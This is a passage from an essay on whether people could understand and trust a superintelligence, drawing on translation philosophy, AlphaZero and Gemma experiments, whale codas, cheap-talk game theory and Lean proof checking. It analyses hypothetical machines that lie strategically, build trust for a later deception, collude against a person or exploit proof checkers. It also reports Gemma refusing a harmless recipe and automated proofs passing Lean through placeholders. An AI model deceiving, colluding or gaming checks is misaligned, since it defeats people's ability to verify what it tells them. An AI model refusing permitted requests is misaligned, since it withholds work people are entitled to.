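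Untrained models, with random weights, scored higher than trained ones, 0.864 against 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore came from the networks' design rather than anything they had learned about the world. Since CKA tends to give wide networks high scores, the absolute figures may not mean much. But a model's layers usually all have the same width, so width is unlikely to explain the drop between the early and late layers.

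In mathematics, the models were more alike on problems most of them solved (0.89) than on problems most of them failed (0.76). Across all subjects combined, the pattern was reversed. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to use similar methods. Minsky would have predicted this, but Usama and Chang thought of the explanation after seeing the results and say it needs a separate test.

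### What the networks have in common

Even if all these measurements were beyond dispute, they would be weak evidence about a mind that hadn't learned from human data. People wrote the text, took the photographs and chose what to caption. If two students give the same answers after reading the same textbook, the textbook is a simpler explanation than the structure of reality. Vision networks are a slightly better test than language networks because light doesn't depend on human opinions, but people still chose what to photograph.

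Huh and colleagues also note that researchers often set out to build systems that reason and perform like people, and tend to use designs that suit the available hardware. Networks might therefore converge on humanlike representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) proposes a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on a model of whatever structure generates their own observations. This is easier to defend, but it predicts shared concepts only for minds that observe similar things. The evidence also does not settle whether minds need similar aims to share concepts, as the sceptics claim. Most comparisons involve networks that process pictures or text. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly explored convergence in networks that predict the results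 of actions.

The evidence is more relevant to a superintelligence built from language models. It would probably start with many of our broad categories, because it would have learned them from our descriptions. It could then add others as it trained on problems no human had written about, and it might come to use the old ones differently.

The usual tests might not reveal this, because they compare networks only on examples that people have collected. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two representations can match on one set of inputs and differ on others. The river machine might sort every photograph of cows and floods exactly as Marta would. Its concept of the river basin's condition would not affect the sorting, so it would get a perfect score.

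## How a concept humans lack could be translated

Wittgenstein's remark about the talking lion has at least two readings. On one, a speaker's words get their meaning from what she does with them, and a lion does so few of the things we do that its words would have no place in our lives. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, take Wittgenstein to mean something like this. They are fairly optimistic about understanding lions, which resemble us in many of the relevant ways, but expect more trouble with the living ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which has no obvious goals.

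On the other reading, some of a superintelligence's ideas are too complicated for us to understand, however much of its life we share. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, rewrites the remark to say that if a superintelligence explained itself, we would not understand it.

If the first reading is right, people could make progress by finding an activity they can do with the machine. If the second is right, a shared activity would help only with ideas that humans are capable of understanding.

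### Translating without a dictionary

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist working out a language nobody has translated before, a task he called radical translation. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" as a guess, then tests it by saying "gavagai?" on other occasions and noting whether people agree.

These tests can't rule out some odd alternatives. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and anyone who points at one of these points at all of them. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first she has to work out which of the speakers' expressions means "the same", and a different guess about that expression can make a different translation of "gavagai" fit the speakers' answers. Quine concluded that two complete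 dictionaries could fit everything the speakers would ever say and still conflict, and that no fact would make either one correct.

Donald Davidson, who developed Quine's idea, asked how an interpreter can start when she doesn't know what the speakers believe or what their words mean, and needs one to work out the other. A man who says "gavagai" at a rabbit may mean "rabbit", or he may mean "cat" and have mistaken the rabbit for one. Davidson's answer was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speakers are mostly right about plain matters and mostly consistent. A sentence they agree to only when it rains is then probably about rain.

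Davidson concluded from this, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), that if a creature's noises defeated every attempt at interpretation, we would have no grounds to call them language. To recognise noises as language, we have to find beliefs and meanings in them, and doing that is already interpreting them. He allowed for local failures, but he thought we could make sense of them only against a background of general agreement.

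If he is right, we could never have good reason to believe that a machine was speaking a language we couldn't understand at all. But that wouldn't show that no such language exists. Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that people who never developed beyond a mental age of nine couldn't understand general relativity, but would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to understand. Conitzer's ants similarly have no grounds to call human speech a language.

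### Content with no human match

Cappelen and Dever argue that an AI could have alien content, meaning that no human concept matches what its outputs are about. In their example, people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI searches medical records, weather, crime reports and traffic data, and finds a crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a known parasite, or it might cut across our categories of disease, weather and violence, so that we would struggle even to say what kind of thing it was.

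In that case we at least know that the AI is sorting things into a category, and we might learn the category from examples. Cappelen and Dever also imagine an AI that draws maps and keeps improving its methods, first by using unfamiliar geometries, then by merging distances in space with distances in time and politics. Eventually people might not recognise the results as maps.

They give two reasons why radical translation might not always produce an answer. First, we might see that a system was sorting things intelligently but find that none of our categories sorts them the same way. Second, the method might fail to start, because it depends on finding beliefs and desires, and an AI may have nothing like a desire.

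The facts that give an AI's words their meaning could also be alien, so a machine can produce perfect English without meaning what we would mean by it. Philosophers disagree about whether the meaning of human words is fixed by what speakers intend, by the conventions of a community, or by a chain of causes, such as the one that connects our use of "Aristotle" to the man himself. An AI might lack intentions and take no part in conventions. Cappelen and Dever suggest that when the language model GPT-3 produces "snow is white", the meaning might depend partly on how Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, selected and stored the text that the model learned from.

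This could let anything mean anything. Cappelen and Dever imagine a man who claims that his pet rock is saying it's snowing, because the position of a rock's quartz crystals gives its statements their meaning. They answer that whatever fixes meaning must explain how content could play its usual roles, such as guiding action or allowing us to assess it. The position of the crystals doesn't explain that. An AI that steers an economy might pass this test even if its internal states were about something as strange as probabilities over strategies in simulated games.

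Translation pairs an expression in one language with an expression in another that has the same content. If humans lack that content, even a better translator couldn't find a matching human expression. Cappelen and Dever think two kinds of partial understanding would still be possible.

They call one of them bridging, which means looking for a concept of our own that is similar to the alien one, overlaps with it, or has a similar use. For example, "ouch" expresses pain without reporting anything, so no factual statement has the same meaning. But "I am in pain" serves much the same purpose, and someone who always took "ouch" to mean "I am in pain" would rarely go wrong. The river machine could tell Marta that the basin is in a condition a bit like that of soil after too much rain. That is inaccurate, but it may be enough to explain why the water can't wait.

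The other is integration, in which people take over the alien concept and use it themselves. In a weak version, which is easy to achieve, Marta could define "gloobish" as whatever the machine detects when its red light flashes. She could then say that the basin is gloobish today, but she would know no more about the basin than she had already learned from the light. In the version that Cappelen and Dever want, "gloobish" would come to mean the condition itself, as "elm" means elms even for people who rely on a gardener to identify them. They aren't sure that people can rely on a machine in this way, since relying on an expert may involve treating the expert as having knowledge.

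All of their cases are invented, so they show only that alien content is possible. To find out whether any AI has it, somebody would have to try to teach people one of a machine's concepts.

### Concepts people haven't learned and concepts they can't

People may be able to learn a concept that nobody has today. Cappelen and Dever note that physicists before Einstein may have had no way to fully express what "mass" means in relativity. A translator limited to the concepts of 1850 physics would have failed to convey the idea, but students now learn it in a few weeks.

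We can call a concept unlearned if no human has it but some course of examples, explanation and practice would teach it to someone, and unlearnable if no such course would teach it to anyone. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) borrow a related idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied what a learner can do with help but not alone. They expect new words to be useful mainly for ideas within that range, which is wider for an expert than for a beginner.

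A teacher can test whether a student has learned a concept by giving the student new cases to sort. If the student sorts them correctly, the concept is learnable. If the student fails, the concept may be unlearnable, or the teacher may have chosen bad examples or allowed too little time. Many failures would make it more likely that the concept is unlearnable, but they couldn't prove it.

There are also concepts that a few people could learn after decades of study. For most purposes, these are as useless to Marta as concepts no human could learn, because the flood will come on Thursday, long before she could learn them.

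### Explanations too big for a person

Yampolskiy argues that some explanations exceed human capacity. Suppose an AI uses a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant to decide whether to approve her loan. It could list all hundred with their weights, which would be accurate but would tell her very little. If it named only the two most important, she would understand, but the explanation would omit 98 facts that also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them. He concludes that for some decisions no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible.

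He supports this with a theorem about compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits, but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one. So no method can give each of the eight its own shorter code, and the same holds for strings of any length. If we treat a decision and everything behind it as one long string, some such strings can't be shortened without losing information.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns all possible strings, most of which look like random noise. A machine that predicts landslides well has found some regularity in its readings, so we can't use the theorem to judge whether the machine's rule is too long for a person.

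Human explanations aren't completely accurate either. Yampolskiy himself points out that people can't say how they recognise faces. We accept an engineer's explanation of why a bridge collapsed even though it leaves out almost every detail about the bridge's atoms. Marta wants to know whether next week would do, and an explanation that settled that would be good enough even if it left out nine tenths of the machine's reasoning.

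He also argues that a human mind has a finite number of states, so it can't fully understand a mind with many more. This is true if understanding requires a separate state for each thing understood. But Marta understands how counting goes on forever without having a state for every number.

He also predicts a barrier at concepts that would need an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against each other rather than measuring how hard a concept is.

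His most plausible argument is about proofs. An ideal explanation would prove that the decision was right, as a chess program might explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. Proofs can be any length, so some will be too long for one person to read or too intricate to follow. A superintelligence could make only decisions it could explain, but then it would sometimes have to reject a better one.

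People have found ways around the limits of a single unaided mind. Hardly anyone can multiply two twelve-digit numbers in their head, but most people can do it on paper, because they can write down the intermediate results. Notation can also make a hard idea easy. Long division was difficult in Roman numerals, but children now do it with Arabic numerals.

Tools can help people check claims they couldn't check unaided, but may not help them understand why those claims are true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases that no person could have worked through by hand. Mathematicians now accept the theorem, but some complained that the proof gave them no sense of why it was true.

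Mathematicians have also divided up proofs. The classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, took about a hundred authors and more than ten thousand pages. Few people, if any, have understood every page, but specialists understand each part and know how the parts fit together.

This works only if the subject can be split into parts that people can understand separately. Suppose a hundred hydrologists divide the river machine's ten thousand readings equally. If the readings fall into a hundred local groups that can each be summarized in a sentence, the team can put the answer together in an afternoon. But if the answer depends on how each reading combines with every other, there are about 50 million pairs to consider, and only about 1% of them are between readings held by the same hydrologist. Examining any of the other 99% requires figures from two people.

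Yampolskiy is therefore probably right that some accurate explanations are too large and complex for any group of people to understand. His argument doesn't show how common such explanations are, or that we would need them in order to act sensibly.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Researchers have tried to teach people a machine's concepts in chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the activity inside its network. AlphaZero acquired many of them at about the time its knowledge of openings was developing fastest. These findings are better evidence for Minsky's expectation of shared ideas than a comparison of networks that learned from human text, though people invented the rules of chess.

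In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used this common ground to look for concepts that humans lacked. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero selected with worse lines from its search, and looked for a pattern of network activity that separated the two. Each pattern was a candidate concept.

They then filtered the candidates. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. To test whether the concept was new, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than patterns from human games did.

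The students were four grandmasters, each of whom had won some kind of world championship title. They first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. Nobody had given them definitions of the concepts, so whatever they learned came from examples.

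Only four grandmasters took part, and if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all four would have risen by luck one time in 16. No comparison group of grandmasters practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain could have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle or from slightly easier positions in the last round. The result is encouraging, but it needs a larger trial.

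Schut and colleagues call what they found "machine-unique knowledge" in the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). That may be too strong, because a concept missing from a collection of games can still be familiar to a grandmaster who seldom gets to use it.

The filter for teachability also limits what the experiment can show, because it removed concepts that a weaker network couldn't learn, and those are the ones people are most likely to be unable to learn too. The experiment therefore suggests that people could learn some of the machine concepts they lack, but it doesn't show what share. Some of those may stay unlearned for a long time. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Nine years later, Hewitt, Geirhos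 and Kim wrote that nobody yet understood the general idea behind the move.

### New words for machine concepts

Chess players discuss each other's plans with words such as "fork" and "pin", which they developed over many games together. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose that humans and machines should build a shared vocabulary in the same way. The new words would stand for human concepts that a machine should learn and machine concepts that people should learn.

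One objection is that we could describe any machine concept in the words we already have. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but say the description might be very long. Without the word "house", for example, we would have to describe one each time, and we would lose combinations such as "houseboat".

They also think new words would guard against wishful thinking. In 2017 OpenAI found that a single unit in a network tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. That name suggests the network had the human concept of sentiment, whereas an invented name would remind researchers that the network's concept might differ in ways they hadn't noticed.

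A third view is that larger models will come to share our concepts without any such effort. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap between machine concepts and ours may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but should widen again once machines can do things we can't.

Researchers tested the idea by adding an invented word to Gemma, a small language model from Google. They adjusted only the list of numbers that represented the new word, until requests containing it produced the desired kind of answer. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma tended to answer 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number. Random guessing would succeed 69% of the time within ten guesses. A new word that meant roughly "varied" made Gemma's guesses much more diverse.

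They also tried translating from machine to human. They had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word to stand for whatever it scored highly. When they asked for answers that were extremely high in this quality, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe with the opposite quality, Gemma refused on grounds of safety, and refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest. People can learn only a little from this about what the model counts as good.

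In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues went on to ask a newer version of Gemma what its new words meant. They had trained one word for each of seven simple concepts, using 2,100 examples per word. To check the model's description of a word, they used it in a request in place of the word and looked at whether the answers changed in the same way.

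The table gives results for 100 new questions. A score of 0% means the answers were no different from the model's usual ones, and 100% means they showed the concept as strongly as the training examples did.

| Concept | New word | Model's own description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
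| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The model's own descriptions of these words worked nearly as well as the words themselves, even though it had never seen any of them described. The exception was "like", which shows why the check matters, because the model could use the word but couldn't explain it properly.

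Some of the model's explanations made sense only to machines. When the researchers asked it for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, its list included "lack", which no English speaker would guess means "brief". But when they asked the model for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. Both models come from one company and may have picked up the connection from similar training, so other machines may not share it.

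The experiments show that a machine can learn a new word for a concept and can sometimes describe that concept. But nearly all of these words stood for concepts that people already had, such as flattery and brevity, so the experiments don't show that people can learn alien concepts this way. The "lack" example also shows that an explanation can pass a test on machines and still be meaningless to a human.

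### Sperm whales

With AlphaZero and Gemma, researchers had access to the network and knew the task. Scientists who study sperm whales have neither advantage. The whales exchange short sequences of clicks, called codas, mostly when they are close together near the surface. Unlike honeyguides, they don't work with people on a shared task, and they aren't trying to teach us.

Even so, scientists have learned a lot about how codas are built. In 2024, *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations* described 8,719 codas from a clan in the eastern Caribbean. Each coda has one of a few rhythms and one of a few tempos. A whale can also slightly lengthen or shorten the timing in response to the coda before it, or add an extra click. The whales combine these four features freely and respond to them in each other's codas, so the variations aren't just imprecise clicking.

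A team led by the linguist Gašper Beguš then looked at the sound of the clicks as well as their timing. According to ScienceAlert's *Scientists Found Human Speech-Like Patterns in Sperm Whale Clicks*, they studied 3,948 codas from 15 whales and found two types that behave rather like vowels, one with a single main band of resonant frequencies and one with two. The first type lasts longer, and the second has both a short and a long form. Neighbouring sounds can also influence each other, as they do in human speech.

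These findings don't establish what any coda means. According to the 2024 work, the system could in principle express a large number of meanings, but it may actually express few. A pianist can also combine rhythm, tempo and pitch in countless ways without stating anything. Beguš's team compare the patterns in codas to the tones of Mandarin, where a change of tone can turn "mother" into "horse", but they caution, in a Gizmodo article on SoylentNews, that nobody has established what meanings codas convey. Beguš hopes to understand about 20 expressions by 2031, perhaps including verbs for diving and sleeping.

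The categories we use to describe whale codas may be partly our own. In *Using Rhythmic Notation and Musical Analysis on Animal Communication*, Davitt, Eckelberry and colleagues (2026) wrote codas down in Western musical notation and found them about as complex as samples of human rhythm. But this notation assumes that a listener feels a regular beat, and they warn that we can't know how whales perceive rhythm. Quine's linguist may likewise be imposing her own categories when she translates a word as "rabbit".

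Scientists can also look at when whales use particular codas. Bassi (2026), in *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near*, reports that when vessels were around, several whales in the eastern Caribbean left shorter gaps between clicks and used one click pattern more than another. The pattern might mean "ship", or it might just be easier to hear over an engine, like a raised voice in a noisy bar. Place also matters. Simms (2026), in *'Weirdos of the sperm whale world'*, describes recordings that suggest Mediterranean sperm whales may be splitting into two groups with different dialects, so a dictionary for one group might not work for the other.

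### When recordings alone might be enough

A translator usually learns from paired examples, such as the same treaty in French and English, but there are none for whales. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* whether recordings alone could be enough, even if whales talk about different subjects from ours and have a different kind of grammar. They prove limits on how much data a translator would need in two simplified models of language, and confirm them on artificial data. They conclude that translation may be feasible if the animals' communication is complex enough.

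Complexity makes translation easier, as a rough example shows. Suppose whales had 20 signals for 20 known meanings. There would be about 2.4 billion billion ways to match them up, only one of them correct. A wrong match will sometimes produce nonsense, such as "the whale sleeps the squid". If each recorded exchange makes sense under only one in ten of the wrong matches, 20 exchanges should be enough to eliminate practically all of them. In a simpler system, where nine in ten of the wrong matches survive each exchange, it would take more than 400. If the whales had only two signals, used equally often and never combined, no number of recordings would show which signal had which meaning.

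This method needs some idea of what whales are likely to say, so that the translator can recognise nonsense. It also assumes that human language has a match for each signal. If a coda expressed a concept humans lack, the program could still choose the most sensible English sentence, and the translation would be fluent but wrong. The network translator in Jha and colleagues' experiments had an easier task, since both of its languages came from human text.

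### A speaker that can help

Unlike a whale, a superintelligence could know that we are trying to translate it and do much of the translating itself. It could already speak our languages, and it would be better than we are at finding the human concept closest to its own. If the linguist in Quine's story could ask her questions in English, the speaker could answer that he meant the whole rabbit and not its ears. Quine would say that the same doubts arise between any two English speakers, but people still understand each other well enough.

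A superintelligence could also do the teaching itself, which Schut and colleagues had to do for AlphaZero. It could watch where a student went wrong and choose the next example to correct that mistake. If her mistakes showed that the concept was too large for her to grasp, it could design a notation or a measuring instrument, or divide the concept among several people.

Suppose the river machine did this for Marta's hydrologist. It gives its condition of the basin a name, shows her maps of 60 past seasons, and tells her which had the condition. Then it gives her 40 more to sort by herself. If half of them had the condition and she sorts 36 correctly, she has learned something, since someone tossing a coin would get about 20. She may still be unable to say what the condition is, as a grandmaster may be unable to say why a move is strong. But she could look at this week's map and give Marta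 her own opinion about whether the water can wait.

If she still sorted only 20 correctly after months of patient teaching, the concept might be beyond her. The machine could then offer her a rough comparison or a list of predictions to check. It would also need a reason to teach her, and it would have to choose its examples honestly.

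## When its words could be believed

The hydrologist can learn from the river machine's maps only if the machine labelled them honestly. Marta had a simpler version of this problem with the flood warning. A machine that only wanted to use her field for a channel would have sent the same warning.

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't check it. Whether the receiver believes it then depends on the sender's incentives. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a firm that asks job applicants whether they are good. They all say they are, so the firm learns nothing. Eloquence wouldn't make an applicant's answer more informative, and a superintelligence with perfect English would have the same problem.

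### Why a biased sender has to be vague

If the sender and receiver want exactly the same thing, the sender has no reason to lie and cheap talk works well. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what a sender can convey when their interests differ.

In the standard example, the sender knows a number m between 0 and 1, while the receiver knows only that every value is equally likely. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action y. The receiver loses (y − m)² and the sender loses (y − m − b)², so the receiver wants y to equal m and the sender wants it to equal m + b. Both know b.

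Suppose we measure how far a flood will reach up Marta's pasture on a scale from 0 at the riverbank to 1 at the top fence. She wants to clear exactly the part that will flood. The machine wants her to clear 0.05 more, to make room for its diggers. If she believed its reports, it would say 0.35 when the flood would reach 0.30. If she subtracted 0.05 from every report, it would say 0.40 instead. She can't rely on any exact figure, because the machine has a reason to add back whatever she subtracts.

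Marta can still believe the machine if it says only "low", "middle" or "high". She clears the pasture up to the midpoint of the range it names. When the true level is 0.30, "middle" leads her to clear 0.30, slightly less than the machine would like. "High" would lead her to clear 0.73, far more than even the machine wants. The machine can't exaggerate by less than that, so it tells the truth.

For this to work, the machine must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages at each boundary. That makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest range has length a, the lengths of N ranges add up to

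Na + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since a must be greater than 0, N ranges are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With b = 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so there can be at most three ranges. The lowest range has length (1 − 0.6)/3, and the boundaries are at about 0.13 and 0.47. At the lower boundary, the machine would like Marta to clear 0.18, which is halfway between the 0.07 she clears for "low" and the 0.30 she clears for "middle".

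The "high" range covers more than half the pasture, so Marta learns least about the worst floods, which the machine has an incentive to exaggerate. For different values of b, the table gives the maximum number of ranges possible and Marta's typical error (the square root of her average loss) when the machine uses that many.

| Bias (b) | Most ranges possible | Marta's typical error |
|---|---|---|
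| 0.001 | 22 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |

With only one range, the machine sends the same message whatever the level is, so Marta learns nothing. She may learn nothing even if the machine's bias is small, because if she ignores its messages, it has no reason to make them depend on the level, and if they don't depend on the level, she has no reason to listen.

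### What changes when the sender is far more capable

Cheap talk can convey more when the two sides' interests match more closely. The sender's intelligence isn't a factor in Crawford and Sobel's model because they assume that both sides reason perfectly. In their model, Marta knows the machine's bias and draws the right conclusion from each message, so the machine can keep her uninformed but can't systematically mislead her.

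A real farmer wouldn't know whether b was 0 or 0.5, and even a machine that fully shared her interests would find it hard to prove it. The machine might also predict her reactions better than she could, and choose words that would persuade her whatever the evidence. The theory ignores these problems, which makes it too optimistic about talking to a superintelligence. It is also too pessimistic in some ways, because it leaves out penalties for lying, future dealings and ways to check what the machine says.

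### Deposits, records and second opinions

A sender can make a message more believable by taking on a loss that a liar wouldn't accept. Suppose the machine puts hay worth 40 in Marta's barn and lets her keep it if no flood comes by Thursday. An honest machine that is 95% sure of a flood expects to lose 2. A machine that thinks a flood is only 5% likely, but wants the field for its channel, expects to lose 38. If the empty field is worth 15 to that machine, it expects to end up 23 worse off by lying.

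The deposit becomes less convincing as the machine becomes more capable. If the machine learns to make hay for a hundredth of the cost, it loses only 0.38 by lying. Marta might not know this, so she couldn't tell how large a deposit to demand. A machine that controls the dam could also keep its deposit by causing the flood. A better deposit would be something that stays scarce however clever the machine is, such as the only key to the gate, though Marta would have to be sure there was no second key.

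Repeated dealings can also discourage lying. Suppose a lie would gain the machine 15 once, but Marta would never believe the machine again, and her belief is worth 2 to it each week. If each week there is a 90% chance that it will still need her belief the next week, its future credibility is worth 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 18, so it tells the truth. If the chance is 80%, its future credibility is worth only 8, so it lies. A machine that expects to stop needing people soon has less reason to protect its reputation. A more capable machine may also be better at hiding its lies.

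A good record is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks. An honest machine would give Marta a hundred accurate forecasts, but so would a dishonest one that was building trust so that she would believe a later lie about something more important. The record shows that the machine can forecast floods, but not whether it is honest.

Marta could also question two machines separately. Suppose she asks each for yesterday's reading at an upstream gauge, and there are 100 plausible answers. Two liars who picked at random would agree only one time in a hundred. But copies of the same system could probably predict each other's lies, and different systems that both wanted her field empty might choose the same convenient number. More capable systems would be better at this. She would learn more from a machine that gained by exposing the other's lies, unless the two could gain even more by colluding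 against her.

### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Even as the gap in ability grows, people could still check some of a superintelligence's answers, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 and 97 do, even if the answer came from a known liar.

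*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from situations in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie. In the second case, silence can be informative. Suppose the machine can prove the flood level to Marta and always wants her to clear as much as possible. If it offers no proof, she can infer that the level is below the average of 0.5, since the machine would have gained by proving a higher one. But then the average level for a silent machine is 0.25, so a machine that knew the level was above 0.25 would have proved it too. By repeating this reasoning, she can conclude that a silent machine has no flood to report.

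She can reason this way only if she knows what the machine can prove. She might have a fair idea of what a neighbour could prove, but very little idea of what a superintelligence could. Its silence might mean there was no flood, or that it had no proof a person could check.

### Checking a proof without following it

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of an argument follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. In Lean, a programming language designed for this, someone writes a precise statement and its proof, and a small core program accepts or rejects the proof. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, so people can learn that a theorem is true even if its proof comes from a machine they don't trust and no human can follow it.

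Without a checker, a written proof can be little better than an unsupported claim to anyone who can't follow it. Early in 2026, eleven mathematicians tested AI systems on ten unpublished research problems. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the systems produced confident proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review.

More capable systems have since produced proofs faster than experts can read them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, mostly written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and that many of the proofs came with Lean versions. Late in November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de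 IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

The rest depended on human readers or on the company's own checks. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one also invalidated a construction used in the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that about half the results had been released without full verification.

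Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field. He says in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) that only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes another mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A Lean proof could establish such a paper's result even if no one ever understood the text.

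A superintelligence might still look for a flaw in the checker and write a false proof that exploited it. Using several checkers makes this harder. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that some easily defined algebraic expressions cannot be computed efficiently. Anthropic's Lean proof passed three independently built checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Checkers have no goals, so they can't conspire as two AIs might, although they could contain the same programming mistake.

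### Whether the formal statement is the right one

A checked proof shows that the formal statement follows from its definitions and assumptions, but someone still has to judge whether that statement matches what people wanted to know.

*Automation Without Understanding* (Park 2026) describes two attempts to formalize an AI-generated result in Lean, a proof checker. The result, from May 2026, disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In one attempt, an automated system filled gaps in Lean's mathematical library with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. In the other, a team completed the proof by assuming two deep theorems without proving them. This is legitimate if readers notice the assumptions, but Lean confirms only that the conclusion follows from them.

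Even when the theorem is right, the explanation that comes with it may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school-level example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², so the check confirmed the claim without testing the faulty argument.

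Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's best-known proof. In September 2026 the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and published a paper with a Lean version. To bound a given number of derivatives (successive rates of change) of one function, the paper uses four more derivatives of another function. The Lean code uses five more, and so proves a weaker bound by a different method. The researchers say the Lean proof gives no assurance that the paper is right, though they don't claim the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

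They also argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This result concerns the worst case, and people often clear up an ambiguity by asking the writer. But if the writer is the machine whose honesty is in doubt, its account of what it meant is also cheap talk.

Another dispute was about the theorem itself. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous prize problem in mathematical physics. After the Lean code came out, the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objected that the code proved only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes unless the solver also establishes further properties. The author is a fierce critic of the announcement, but he quotes the description, so readers can check the exclusion themselves. The physicists handling the proof later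 published their assessments of this part. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, they had mainly checked that the Lean statements matched the claims in words.

Comparing the two takes much less work than reading a 1,147-page proof, but the people doing it must understand the statement. If the statement used a concept with no human equivalent, they could confirm that it followed from the definitions without understanding what it meant.

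Most questions that matter to Marta also involve facts about the world. The machine could prove that if its readings are accurate and its model of the river is right, the water will reach her field on Thursday. She would still have to check the readings, perhaps by walking to a gauge.

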